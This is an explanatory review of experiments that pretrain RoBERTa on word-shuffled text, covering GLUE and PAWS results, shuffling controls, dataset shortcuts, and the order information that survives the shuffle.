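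The researchers shuffled each sentence only once, so the corpus stayed the same size and the model never saw two different scrambles of one sentence. To check how much of the original order survived, they computed BLEU scores, which measure how many word sequences two texts share, on a million sentences. A score of 1 means the texts are identical. Counting sequences of up to four words, the scores were 0.04 when single words were shuffled, 0.23 for runs of two words, 0.41 for runs of three and 0.55 for runs of four. Shuffling longer runs therefore leaves a lot of normal text in place, which makes the single-word shuffle the strictest test.

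### Scores after fine-tuning

The researchers used seven GLUE tasks and PAWS, a dataset that tests whether a model can distinguish paraphrases from sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives the example of "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".

The table gives accuracy in percent on the development sets (the "matched" one for MNLI), except for CoLA, where the score is 100 times the correlation with human judgements. Each score is the mean of five fine-tuning runs. The last column averages the seven accuracies.

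| Pretraining | QNLI | RTE | QQP | SST-2 | MRPC | PAWS | MNLI | CoLA | Average without CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 92.45 | 73.62 | 91.25 | 93.75 | 89.09 | 94.49 | 86.08 | 52.45 | 88.7 |
| Runs of four shuffled | 91.65 | 70.94 | 91.39 | 92.46 | 86.90 | 94.26 | 83.79 | 35.25 | 87.3 |
| Runs of three shuffled | 91.56 | 69.75 | 91.22 | 91.97 | 86.22 | 94.03 | 83.83 | 40.78 | 86.9 |
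| Runs of two shuffled | 90.51 | 70.00 | 91.33 | 91.78 | 85.90 | 93.53 | 83.45 | 50.83 | 86.6 |
| Single words shuffled | 89.05 | 68.48 | 91.01 | 90.41 | 86.06 | 89.69 | 82.64 | 31.08 | 85.3 |
| Words shuffled across 512 tokens | 84.97 | 56.09 | 90.15 | 86.11 | 79.41 | 77.30 | 77.58 | 12.54 | 78.8 |
| Natural order, no position embeddings | 77.59 | 54.78 | 87.78 | 83.21 | 72.78 | 57.22 | 63.35 | 2.37 | 71.0 |
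| Random words, equal probability | 77.69 | 53.84 | 85.92 | 84.00 | 71.35 | 58.43 | 72.10 | 8.89 | 71.9 |
| Random words, natural frequency | 66.94 | 53.70 | 85.57 | 83.17 | 70.57 | 58.59 | 71.93 | 0.92 | 70.1 |
| None (random weights) | 62.17 | 52.97 | 81.53 | 82.00 | 70.32 | 56.62 | 65.70 | 8.06 | 67.3 |

The model pretrained only on word-shuffled sentences scored an average of 3.3 points lower than the natural-order model. The gap was 0.2 points on QQP. On PAWS, where the researchers had expected the shuffled models to struggle, it scored 89.69%, compared with 94.49% for the natural-order model. When the shuffling kept runs of four words intact, the average gap shrank to 1.3 points and the PAWS gap to 0.2.

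Pretraining on random words helped much less. The unigram model averaged 18.6 points below the natural-order model and less than 3 points above a model with no pretraining, so RoBERTa learns little that helps with these tasks from word frequencies alone. The model without position embeddings did about as badly even though it was pretrained on normal text, probably because it had no information about which words were close together.

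Sinha and colleagues pretrained three models on each corpus but fine-tuned only one of them, picked at random. The spread they report therefore includes variation from fine-tuning but not from pretraining, and differences of a few tenths of a point between the n-gram models could easily be noise.

### The share of pretraining's benefit that survives

Raw scores make the word-shuffled model look closer to the natural one than it is, because fine-tuning alone achieves a lot. Without any pretraining, RoBERTa still reaches 82.0% on SST-2 and 81.5% on QQP. A better measure is the share of pretraining's benefit that the shuffled model keeps:

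share retained = (shuffled − random weights) / (natural − random weights)

For QNLI, this is (89.05 − 62.17) / (92.45 − 62.17), or 89%. The share is 98% on QQP, 87% on PAWS, 84% on MRPC, 83% on MNLI, 75% on RTE and 72% on SST-2. The average across all seven tasks is 84%.

The ranking of tasks changes when the loss is measured as a share of the benefit from pretraining. SST-2, a sentiment task that models can solve mostly from keywords, lost only 3.3 points, but pretraining adds less than 12 points on this task, so the loss is more than a quarter of the benefit. PAWS lost more points but a smaller share of the benefit.

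Sinha and colleagues define a measure called the relative difference, but the values they print do not match their formula. The formula divides the shuffled model's drop in score by the difference between the natural model's score and chance. For QNLI, that gives (92.45 − 89.05) / (92.45 − 50), or 8.0%. The printed value is 3.70, close to the result of dividing the drop by the natural model's whole score. The printed value for PAWS with runs of two, 9.06, fits neither calculation, so the raw scores are safer to use.

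### Words mixed across sentences

The model trained on the 512-token shuffle scored 77.58% on MNLI, 77.3% on PAWS and 56.09% on RTE. On RTE, it kept only 15% of the benefit of pretraining, compared with 75% for the model trained on shuffled single sentences. On average across the seven accuracy tasks, it kept 54%, compared with 84%.

Pretraining on words from the same passage instead of random words raises the average score in the table from 70.1% to 78.8%. Keeping each sentence's words together raises it to 85.3%, and putting them in the right order raises it to 88.7%. Knowing which words share a sentence therefore adds 6.5 points, about twice as much as knowing their order within it. The PAWS score for the 512-token shuffle is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points across fine-tuning runs, but without PAWS the two gains are still 5.6 and 3.1 points.

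Shuffling words only within sentences preserves some information about locality, which affects how to interpret the main result. A word's grammatical partners, such as the subject of a verb or the noun that an adjective describes, are nearly always in the same sentence, so after shuffling they are still only a few words away. The shuffled text also shows which words the writer put together in a sentence, which could not be recovered from a bag of words of the whole passage. "Co-occurrence statistics" in this experiment therefore means co-occurrence within a sentence, a much richer signal than co-occurrence within a page.

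### Shuffling the fine-tuning and test data

The word-shuffled model may do so well because the tasks don't need word order, or because it learned about word order during fine-tuning. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues took models pretrained on natural, word-shuffled and random text, fine-tuned each one separately on natural and on word-shuffled examples, and tested every resulting model on both kinds. For the shuffled tests, they made 100 permutations of every example. They left QQP out of the experiment.

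| Pretrained on | Fine-tuned on | Tested on | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | SST-2 | PAWS | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | Natural | 86.08 | 92.45 | 73.62 | 89.09 | 93.75 | 94.49 | 52.44 |
| Natural | Natural | Shuffled | 68.11 | 81.08 | 56.72 | 75.94 | 80.78 | 62.22 | 4.77 |
| Natural | Shuffled | Natural | 82.99 | 89.32 | 57.90 | 79.71 | 89.12 | 72.03 | 0.00 |
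| Natural | Shuffled | Shuffled | 79.96 | 87.51 | 59.07 | 79.17 | 86.11 | 65.15 | 1.40 |
| Shuffled | Natural | Natural | 82.64 | 89.05 | 68.48 | 85.97 | 90.41 | 89.69 | 31.07 |
| Shuffled | Natural | Shuffled | 76.67 | 87.21 | 65.80 | 81.84 | 83.94 | 62.86 | 23.06 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | Natural | 79.87 | 87.81 | 65.65 | 82.51 | 86.45 | 73.34 | 24.53 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | Shuffled | 79.75 | 88.21 | 64.88 | 82.65 | 86.25 | 63.15 | 22.43 |

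The second row repeats the test-time shuffling experiments. The natural-order model scored 68.11% on shuffled MNLI, close to the 67% that the results in *UnNatural Language Inference* imply for RoBERTa-large. Fine-tuning on shuffled examples raised the score to 79.96%, almost the same as Hessel and Schofield's 79.8% for BERT. About two thirds of the original 18-point loss therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with shuffled input.

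QNLI is the clearest case of a task that hardly needs word order. A model pretrained, fine-tuned and tested only on shuffled sentences still scored 88.21%, about 4 points below a model given normal sentences throughout. PAWS depends heavily on word order. The word-shuffled model scored 89.69% on normal PAWS examples but 62.86% when the test sentences were shuffled, so it was using word order in the test. Its training included natural word order only during fine-tuning, so it must have learned most of this skill then.

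One can make the same comparison for every task. The first model is pretrained, fine-tuned and tested on shuffled words, the second is pretrained on shuffled words but fine-tuned and tested on natural word order, and the third uses natural word order at all three stages.

| Task | Shuffled at all stages | Gain from natural order in fine-tuning and test | Further gain from natural order in pretraining |
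|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 88.2 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| MNLI | 79.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| MRPC | 82.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| SST-2 | 86.3 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| RTE | 64.9 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| PAWS | 63.2 | 26.5 | 4.8 |
| CoLA | 22.4 | 8.6 | 21.4 |

On the five GLUE tasks apart from CoLA, word order adds only 4 to 9 points altogether. Both explanations are partly right, but for different tasks. Most of what the models do on GLUE doesn't require word order, and fine-tuning supplies most of the order that PAWS needs. But fine-tuning does not fully replace pretraining on naturally ordered text. On QNLI, MNLI, RTE and CoLA, natural order adds more in pretraining than in fine-tuning, though the RTE and CoLA figures are noisy, with standard deviations of up to 6 points on RTE and over 20 on CoLA.

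The two gains also depend on each other. When fine-tuning and test data were both shuffled, the natural-order model scored 79.96% on MNLI and the word-shuffled model 79.75%. On QNLI and SST-2, the word-shuffled model scored slightly higher. What the natural-order model had learned about word order in pretraining didn't help when the task data was shuffled.

On all seven tasks, fine-tuning on shuffled sentences lowered the natural-order model's score on normal sentences more than the word-shuffled model's. The natural-order model then scored lower than the word-shuffled model on RTE (57.9% against 65.7%), MRPC and CoLA. Sinha and colleagues propose that this happens because a model pretrained on normal text represents normal and shuffled sentences very differently, so what it learns from one kind transfers badly to the other.

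This transfer sometimes works. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), researchers shuffled 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the words in a set of instructions, fine-tuned Llama-8B on them and tested it on unaltered benchmarks. Shuffling at least half of the words often gave strong results, and in some cases the model trained on fully shuffled instructions beat the one trained on normal instructions. The researchers suggest that the noise may help the model learn the core of a task rather than particular wordings. Llama had already been pretrained on a lot of normal text, so this corresponds to the third row of the crossed table, where accuracy on MNLI and QNLI fell by only about 3 points.

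### How fast fine-tuning teaches order

If fine-tuning teaches word order, a model pretrained on shuffled text should need more examples to reach the same accuracy as one pretrained on normal text. Sinha and colleagues tested this by training their models on increasingly large blocks of task data, from 64 examples to as many as 10,000, and measuring the loss on held-out examples. They combined the losses into a minimum description length, the number of bits needed to encode the labels using the model. This length is shorter for models that learn the task from fewer examples.

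The natural-order model had the shortest description length on every task. Its lead was large on RTE, CoLA and PAWS, the three tasks that depend most on order. On PAWS, the lead shrank as the models saw more examples. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on large datasets has mostly cancelled out the effect of word order in pretraining, and that tests with few training examples might show a larger effect.

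The benefit of natural order also appears late in pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned intermediate versions of the natural-order model, scores on all tasks rose quickly during the first 20 to 25 passes through the corpus. On some tasks, word order began to help only after 30 to 50 passes.

PAWS-Wiki, the version of PAWS used in these experiments, has plenty of training pairs (49,401), but they were not enough on their own to teach a model word order. The unigram model was fine-tuned on the same pairs, in normal order and with position embeddings, and scored 58.59%. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 56%, since 44.2% of the pairs are paraphrases. Something in the shuffled sentences must have prepared the model pretrained on them to learn about order quickly. That model probably had not learned a complete grammar, since *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the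 lens of linear distance* (2026) used the released word-shuffled model as a control and found that it does not recover the grammatical tree of a sentence at any depth.

### A shortcut in PAWS

The PAWS result is the most surprising in the experiment, so it matters whether the dataset tests sensitivity to word order. Zhang and colleagues made about 56,000 of their pairs by swapping words of the same kind within a sentence, such as two adjectives or two place names, and keeping the result if a language model assigned it about the same probability as the original. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" Human raters judged 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs not to be paraphrases. About 27,000 more pairs, all from Wikipedia, came from back translation, in which a program translates a sentence into German and back into English. This tends to move phrases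 or replace a word while keeping the meaning, and raters accepted 95% of these pairs as paraphrases.

How a pair was built therefore nearly determines the correct answer, and a model might learn to recognise the construction method. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by also pairing swapped sentences with back translations of the original. If the swap changed the meaning and the translation kept it, the new pair is a non-paraphrase that differs in both words and word order.

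A shortcut remained in at least one version of the dataset. Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, examined PAWS-QQP, which uses questions from the website Quora. They measured how far apart the first swapped word stands in the two sentences:

relative swapping distance = (difference in the word's position) / (length of the longer sentence)

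In one pair, "specific" is the fourth token of the first sentence and the eighth of the second. The longer sentence has 14 tokens including punctuation, so the distance is 4/14, or about 0.29. Pairs with a smaller distance were more likely to be paraphrases. A linear classifier given only this distance reached 71.34% accuracy, compared with 80.13% for BERT and 90.81% for RoBERTa. The fine-tuned models also answered "not a paraphrase" more often when the distance was large.

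The linear classifier's accuracy, which Yu and Ettinger call comparably good, may be only slightly better than always answering "no". Only 31.3% of the pairs in PAWS-QQP are paraphrases, so if the evaluation set has the same balance, always answering "no" would score about 69%. The classifier would then get fewer than 20 more of the set's 677 pairs right. RoBERTa's 90.81% cannot come from this shortcut alone. Fine-tuning on PAWS-QQP did not help the models tell apart two-word phrases such as "law school" and "school law", and it left BERT's internal representations almost unchanged. These results are better evidence that models can pass the test without much understanding.

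No one has shown that the swapping-distance cue also exists in PAWS-Wiki. Even if it does, PAWS would not become a bag-of-words task, because swapping distance depends on word positions. But a model could then do fairly well by comparing where the same word appears in two sentences, without working out who did what in either. This comparison is probably easy to learn in fine-tuning, which would help explain why the word-shuffled model caught up so quickly.

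Words alone also give some information about the answers in PAWS. The model pretrained on natural word order scored 65.15% when fine-tuned and tested on shuffled sentences, about 9 points above always answering "no". Back translation, unlike swapping, replaces words, so a difference in vocabulary between two sentences may hint at the answer.

### The unreliable CoLA scores

CoLA tests grammar, so it should depend on word order more than the other tasks, and its scores do fall the most. The word-shuffled model scored 31.08 against 52.45 for the natural-order model, keeping 52% of the benefit of pretraining. But scores varied so much across the five fine-tuning runs for each model that one can hardly rank the models. The standard deviation was 21.2 for the natural-order model, 10.0 for the word-shuffled model and 32.2 for the model pretrained on shuffled four-word sequences. That last model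 averaged 35.25, while the one pretrained on shuffled two-word sequences averaged 50.83, even though four-word sequences keep more of the original order.

Sinha and colleagues also trained a control with varied shuffling seeds, and its results are another indication of how noisy the scores are. The control scored within half a point of the original word-shuffled model on six tasks, but it scored 50.14 on CoLA, compared with the original's 31.07. The researchers suggest that a difference in initialization may explain this. If so, chance can change a CoLA score by as much as the gap between natural and shuffled pretraining. The control also did better on PAWS, with 91.99%, which halves the accuracy lost to shuffling on that task.

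A model can score low on CoLA for reasons unrelated to word order. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) trained two versions of BERT on text with the letters scrambled inside each word. These models reached average GLUE scores of 0.675 and 0.694 out of 1 but did very poorly on CoLA. A comparison model also did badly on it, and the paper suggests that all the models may have had too little training. Weak models seem to fail CoLA for many reasons. The crossed experiment gives firmer evidence that CoLA requires word order, because the natural-order model scored 0 in every run after fine-tuning on shuffled sentences.

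### Weak benchmarks or redundant word order

Sinha and colleagues conclude in their abstract that masked language models succeed on later tasks "almost entirely" because they model higher-order co-occurrence statistics. Further on in the abstract they write "largely", which fits the results better, since a model that keeps 84% of pretraining's benefit on average, and less than three quarters on SST-2, has lost a meaningful part of it. The comparison with the unigram model supports the weaker claim well. Most of what pretraining contributes to GLUE scores depends on which words appear in the same sentence, and a model can learn this from scrambled text.

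The researchers leave open what this implies about language. One reading is that the benchmarks are weak. If a model can score 88% on QNLI without ever seeing a sentence in order, QNLI does not test whether a model understands sentences, and harder tests would reveal the difference. The other reading is that understanding language depends less on word order than linguists tend to suppose, because the world is orderly and the words alone often make the event easy to guess. The researchers also mention that real command of syntax might show only in rare cases, which average scores hide.

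PAWS provides evidence for both readings. Restoring word order at all stages raises scores by 31 points on PAWS and by at most 9 on the GLUE tasks other than CoLA, so a benchmark can make order matter if its designers choose examples for that purpose. But people seldom ask two questions that differ only in word order and mean different things. Among the 400,000 pairs of real questions in QQP, Zhang and colleagues found only about 1,000 with exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. GLUE's insensitivity to order may therefore be partly a fair reflection of the text it samples, and still make it a poor test of whether a model can use order when the meaning depends on it.

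Both readings assume that the shuffled corpus contained only co-occurrence statistics. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues examined the shuffled models in *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It* and found that they retain some information about word order, partly because of how the text was shuffled.

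## Order information that survives the shuffling

The word-shuffled RoBERTa averaged 85.3% on the seven accuracy tasks, while the model without position embeddings averaged 71.0%, even though it was pretrained on normal text. This gap suggests that shuffled text keeps some information about word order, since a model pretrained on it would otherwise gain nothing from position embeddings. Abdou and colleagues tried to explain the gap by testing the models that Sinha and colleagues had released, examining what the position embeddings had learned, and looking for the source of that information in the shuffled text.

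To remove all order information, a shuffle would have to give every arrangement of a sentence's tokens the same probability. Neighbouring tokens would then be no more related than distant ones in the same sentence, and "dog" would come before "bites" as often as after it. Knowing a token's position in its sentence would not improve any prediction, so training would not push the position embeddings towards any pattern. If the embeddings do develop a pattern, something in the text must depend on position.

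### Two tests for order information

Both tests use normal English sentences of up to 30 tokens and leave the models' weights unchanged. In the precedence test, Abdou and colleagues joined the final-layer vectors of two words from a sentence and trained a logistic regression to predict which word came first. In the position test, they trained a linear regression to predict a word's position from its vector. They evaluated this regression on words absent from its training data, so memorising where particular words tend to occur would not help. R² is the share of the variation in position that the regression accounts for.

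| Pretraining | Precedence, 2,000 examples | Precedence, 5,000 examples | Precedence, 10,000 examples | Position (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 81.50% | 81.74% | 80.40% | 0.68 |
| Single words shuffled | 65.96% | 64.98% | 71.82% | 0.60 |
| Natural order, no position embeddings | 50.41% | 53.35% | 50.22% | 0.03 |

Guessing would score 50% on precedence. The test sentences were in normal order, and the shuffled model received the correct position of every token along with the words. It could therefore do well just by carrying those positions through 12 layers in a form that a linear classifier could read, without having learned that "the" usually comes before its noun. The scores support a narrower claim than Abdou and colleagues' conclusion that shuffled models contain substantial information about the original word order. The model without position embeddings was bound to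 do badly because its input contained no order information. A more telling comparison would be a model with position embeddings that was pretrained on randomly drawn words, but the paper gives no scores for one on these tests.

The position embeddings are better evidence. Abdou and colleagues calculated the correlation between the embeddings of every pair of positions. In the full-size shuffled models, the correlation changed steadily with distance over short stretches. It depended on how far apart two positions were, not on where in the text they were. Position embeddings start out random, so this pattern must have come from the shuffled text.

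### Intact words, short sentences and sentence length

The surviving order information comes mainly from shuffling before tokenization. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words, and the tokenizer then split them into subwords, so the subwords of each word stayed together in order. For example, if the tokenizer splits "moonflowers" into "moon" and "flowers", shuffling the words of "The gardener planted moonflowers" might give the tokens "gardener", "moon", "flowers", "The", "planted". If training hides "flowers", the best clue is the token immediately before it, which the model can find using position embeddings. Shuffling the subwords instead might give "planted", "flowers", "gardener", "The", "moon", where the clue could be anywhere in the sentence.

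This leak probably affects more than rare words. In the shuffled samples that Sinha and colleagues print, punctuation moves with the word it is attached to, as in "trumpets," and "more." RoBERTa's tokenizer separates punctuation from words, so a comma in the shuffled corpus still directly follows the same word as in the original. Neither paper draws this inference, but it would mean that nearly every sentence kept some neighbouring tokens in their original order.

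Abdou and colleagues also point out that some pairs of neighboring words stay together by chance, especially in short sentences. A random shuffle keeps about one original pair on average, whatever the sentence's length, which is 5% of the pairs in a 20-word sentence and 20% in a five-word sentence. They counted the surviving subword pairs in 50,000 sentences and found a significant overlap with the originals, which was larger when they shuffled words than when they shuffled subwords.

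However, a model could not learn anything about order from chance survival alone. In a uniformly random arrangement, original neighbours are no more likely than any other two words to end up side by side, and when they do, both orders are equally likely. Short sentences are informative because of the rule that no word may stay in its original place. "Dogs bite men" has six arrangements, but the rule permits only "bite men Dogs" and "men Dogs bite". Each keeps one original pair, and neither contains a reversed pair such as "bite Dogs". With four words, the nine permitted arrangements contain eight original pairs and seven reversed ones, so the effect almost disappears. This calculation, which is in neither paper, suggests that chance pairs matter less than Abdou and colleagues imply.

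The last leak comes from sentence length. Some words, such as "thank", are common in short sentences, and others occur mostly in long ones. Only long sentences have a 25th token, so the words at position 25 differ from those at position 5, even after a perfect shuffle. Suppose short sentences have 10 tokens and make up three quarters of a corpus, and long ones have 30. Short sentences take 80% of their words from list A and 20% from list B, and long sentences do the reverse. List A then supplies 65% of the words at position 5 (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) but only 20% at position 25. Position therefore helps to predict the word, although it gives no information about the original word order.

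### Experiments with small models

To separate these effects, Abdou and colleagues trained much smaller versions of RoBERTa, each with one attention head and a 5,000-subword vocabulary. They trained each model for 24 hours on one GPU, using 100,000 sentences from books. The models differed only in how the researchers had prepared the text.

| Training text | Possible sources of order information | Correlations between position embeddings |
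|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled, then split into subwords | Intact words, chance pairs, sentence length | Regular bands of stronger and weaker correlation, as in the full-size models |
| Split into subwords, then shuffled | Chance pairs, sentence length | A pattern, but without the bands |
| Subwords drawn from the whole corpus, sentence lengths kept | None | No pattern |
| Subwords drawn from two lists, depending on sentence length | Sentence length | A pattern |

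The last row uses nearly the same set-up as the example above. Abdou and colleagues split the vocabulary into two halves of about equal total frequency and chose a length cutoff that put equal numbers of the corpus's tokens in short and long sentences. They drew 80% of the tokens in short sentences from one half and 80% of those in long sentences from the other. In the third row, words have no connection to length, so comparing the two rows isolates the length effect well.

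The comparison between the first two rows is also fairly clean and links the bands to intact words. No experiment isolates chance pairs. The small vocabulary probably exaggerates the effect of intact words, because a tokenizer with 5,000 subwords splits many more words than RoBERTa's does. The length effect may be weaker in the full-size models. Their 512-token contexts contain several sentences, so a token's position is only weakly related to the length of its sentence.

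The researchers did not intend these models for fine-tuning, so the experiments show that the leaks exist but not how many points each adds on GLUE.

### Attention to neighbouring tokens

If nearby tokens are useful because shuffling leaves words intact, a model trained on shuffled text should have learned to attend to them. Abdou and colleagues tested this on 100 sentences from books. For every token, in each layer and attention head, they found which token it attended to most and recorded that token's offset, or relative position. In the shuffled "gardener moonflowers The planted", if "flowers" attends most to "moon", the offset is −1.

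In the model without position embeddings, the offsets were spread fairly evenly. The word-shuffled model often attended to adjacent tokens, even in its lowest layer. The small models showed a similar difference between word shuffling and subword shuffling, which again suggests that intact words are the cause. The method considers only each token's strongest connection, but it shows that the shuffled model uses its position embeddings rather than merely storing them.

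Fine-tuning doesn't seem able to teach a model to use word positions from scratch. Abdou and colleagues added randomly initialized, trainable position embeddings to the model pretrained without them, then fine-tuned it on five GLUE tasks. Only the MNLI score improved, and adding random noise to the model also raised that score slightly, so the gain probably had nothing to do with position. Replacing the natural-order model's position embeddings with a fixed mathematical pattern before fine-tuning lowered its scores significantly. The rest of the network evidently has to learn to use position information during pretraining.

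This helps explain how the word-shuffled model caught up on PAWS. Its pretraining data contained no normal sentences, but the model still learned to compare tokens by position, and fine-tuning could build on that.

### One seed for every sentence

Sinha and colleagues raise another possible leak of order information in their appendix. The shuffling program used the same random seed for every sentence, so all sentences of the same length may have received the same permutation, which a model could in principle learn to undo. Abdou and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

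The printed samples suggest that this happened. The first ten lines of the corpus include two sentences of 15 words, not counting some stray quotation marks. One lists other names for a genus of plants and the other describes an old medical text. The single-word shuffle rearranges both in exactly the same way, with the second word first, the eighth second, the eleventh third and so on. There are about 480 billion ways to arrange 15 words so that none stays in its place, so the match can't plausibly be a coincidence. Sinha and colleagues do not mention it, and the two sentences are shuffled differently from each other in the samples with runs of two words.

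This permutation also keeps more of the original order than a typical one. Four of the 14 pairs of neighbouring words stay together in order, compared with an average of about one for random permutations. The seventh, eighth and ninth words of the shuffled sentence were always consecutive in the original, such as "referred to as" in one of the samples. If the program used this permutation throughout, every 15-word sentence in the corpus had normal word order at the same three places.

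Using this information would still be difficult. A model would have to find where each sentence begins, work out its length and learn a separate rule for every length. Rare words that split into several tokens would also shift all the later positions. In later experiments, GPT-2 learned fixed shuffles more easily than random ones, but the task is different for a masked model that reads several sentences at once.

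If the original model had benefited from undoing the shuffle, the control model with varied seeds should have scored lower.

| Task | Same seed for all sentences | Varied seeds |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 68.48 | 68.41 |
| MRPC | 85.97 | 85.75 |
| SST-2 | 90.41 | 90.17 |
| QQP | 91.01 | 91.02 |
| QNLI | 89.05 | 89.50 |
| MNLI | 82.64 | 82.92 |
| PAWS | 89.69 | 91.99 |
| CoLA | 31.07 | 50.14 |

The control did slightly better overall, averaging 85.7% accuracy compared with 85.3%, excluding CoLA. It gained most on PAWS and CoLA, the tasks most sensitive to order, where removing a useful leak should have hurt most. CoLA scores are too noisy to interpret, but the gain on PAWS is several times the spread between fine-tuning runs.

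It is unclear how strict this control was, because the paper describes it in two ways. In the text, every sentence had a different seed, but in the caption of the results table, the seed differed between "shards", each a fifth of the corpus. Under the second description, the program would have used about five permutations for each sentence length, making the shuffle harder to undo but not random. Even then, some drop in the scores would be likely if the original model had relied on a single rule per length.

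Sinha and colleagues also measured perplexity on text shuffled in different ways, masking one word at a time. Most of the models trained on shuffled text had their lowest perplexity on text shuffled in the same way as their training data. They could have learned the permutation, or they could have learned how long the intact runs usually are. The seed therefore looks like a flaw in the data that probably did not inflate the benchmark scores.

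### What else is lost without position embeddings

The model without position embeddings may not be an ideal example of learning without word order. Reordering its input cannot change its predictions, but removing the embeddings also takes away several other things.

Every masked word enters the network as the same mask token. Without position embeddings, all the masks in a context have identical inputs, attend to the same tokens and produce identical outputs in every layer, so the model has to make the same prediction for each of them. In pretraining, RoBERTa hides about 15% of its tokens, or roughly 77 in a context of 512, and replaces most of them with masks.

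Suppose the missing words in "the dog ___ the man and the cat ___ the milk" are "bit" and "drank". A model without positions can't assign them to different gaps, so even if it identifies both words, it can at best give each a probability of one half. More generally, suppose a model with positions gives the correct word in each gap a probability of *q*, and *m* gaps require entirely different words. A model without positions must make the same prediction for every gap. Its best option is the average of the *m* separate predictions, which gives each correct word a probability of *q*/*m* and raises perplexity from 1/*q* to *m*/*q*. The increase is smaller if some gaps have likely words in common.

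Position embeddings still give a word-shuffled model rough information about which words belong to the same sentence, because those words stay close together. A model without position embeddings receives the whole context as a single bag of words. Sinha and colleagues recognised this difference and trained their 512-token-shuffle model partly to make the comparison fairer. It averaged 78.8%, so removing sentence boundaries from the shuffled text closes about 6.5 points of the 14.3-point gap.

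Part of the remaining gap may come from fine-tuning, because Sinha and colleagues left out position embeddings at that stage too. Without them, RoBERTa cannot tell which of two input sentences a word belongs to. On MNLI, the model without position embeddings therefore could not separate the premise from the hypothesis. This would help explain why it scored 63.35%, below the 65.70% of a model that had position embeddings but no pretraining. Word-shuffled models do not have this problem, so the 14.3 points do not measure how much order information survived the shuffle.

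Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, tested how the number of masked words affects a model's need for position information. They used an artificial language with a vocabulary of 1,261 words and a mean sentence length of 12.5 words. Its sentences come from a grammar with known probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability of each missing word. They did this first with the remaining words in order, then with those words sorted alphabetically. The second calculation gives the best prediction possible from a bag of words. They then trained small BERT models with and without position embeddings.

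With one word masked, the correct probabilities with and without word order were close, so order added little. The gap grew with each additional mask. At each level of masking, the model with position embeddings stayed close to the ordered probabilities, and the model without them matched the unordered ones better. The second model had therefore learned its task about as well as the available information allowed. The table shows the models' perplexities, counting only the actual missing word as correct.

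| Masked words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With position embeddings | 15.12 | 17.06 | 17.60 | 19.02 | 20.24 | 20.37 |
| Without position embeddings | 20.14 | 41.93 | 55.45 | 70.64 | 93.58 | 107.46 |
| Ratio | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.3 |

The ratio grows almost in step with the number of masks, as it would if most of the damage came from sharing one prediction among all the gaps. Lasri and colleagues do not separate this effect from the loss of information about the order of the visible words. The single-mask ratio is a better guide to that loss, because there is only one gap to predict. It is only 1.3, although the artificial language has a fixed word order. The researchers warn that natural languages may behave differently.

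The same problem affects the perplexities that Haviv and colleagues measured for RoBERTa-large, which were 147.18 without position embeddings and 4.06 with them. Lasri and colleagues argue that the size of that gap depends heavily on how many tokens are masked. Causal models predict one token at a time, and this, along with the causal mask, may partly explain why they do so well without position embeddings.

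### Which conclusions the leaks weaken

Sinha and colleagues wrote that their results overwhelmingly support the view that word order does not matter during pretraining, provided that the model can learn it during fine-tuning. The order information left in their shuffled text weakens this claim considerably. Neighbouring tokens still appeared in a reliable order, and the model learned from them to attend by position. Experiments by Abdou and colleagues, who added position embeddings only after pretraining, suggest that fine-tuning could not have taught order to a model that had not already learned this. Success on PAWS after shuffled pretraining is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn order from a task alone.

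The leaks are less of a problem for the claim that co-occurrence within sentences accounts for most of what pretraining adds on GLUE. The order that survives the shuffle is mainly that of the pieces inside a word, which carries no information about who bit whom. The unigram model is a useful check here, though neither paper uses it this way. Sinha and colleagues built its corpus by drawing whole words and names, so the pieces of each word should have stayed together too, and the model had position embeddings. Yet it did little better than a model with no pretraining, so intact words are not enough by themselves. They may still help more when combined with real sentences, where a model can apply what it has learned about positions to words that belong together.

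The results with longer runs hardly depend on the leaks, since those models received plenty of normal word order by design. The leaks also do not change the finding that most GLUE tasks need little word order, because experiments with shuffled fine-tuning and test data support it too. The finding does not extend to all benchmarks, since Abdou and colleagues measured larger losses for the shuffled models on several harder tasks.

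*Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) retested the shuffled models on word analogies and found only slight differences between them and the natural-order model, while the model without position embeddings did much worse. The paper's possible explanations include surviving order information, tasks that don't need order, and models that don't rely on it, but it notes that none has been widely validated. A direct test would be to pretrain a full-size RoBERTa on text shuffled after subword segmentation, with a new seed for every sentence, and fine-tune it on the same tasks. Abdou and colleagues trained only their small models on such text, so it is still unknown how many GLUE points depend on intact words.

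## The bigram-shift probe and other tests of what representations hold

Part of a fine-tuned model's score comes from what it learned from the task's own examples. Researchers isolate what it learned in pretraining by freezing its weights and testing it with probes or minimal pairs. Sinha and colleagues used both methods on their RoBERTa models pretrained on shuffled text, and got conflicting results about how much grammar the models had learned.

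### How the bigram-shift task works

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski et al., 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for vectors that represent whole sentences. The bigram-shift task (BShift) swaps two random adjacent words in half of the sentences, so that "What are you doing out there?" becomes "What you are doing out there?" The probe has to tell the altered sentences from the intact ones.

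The sentences come from a large collection of books and have 5 to 28 words. The probe trains on 100,000 of them, and another 10,000 are used to choose its settings and 10,000 to test it. It is a small neural network with 50 to 200 hidden units, and its only input is the sentence's vector. Logistic regression scored only a few points lower, so most of the relevant information is easy to extract from the vectors.

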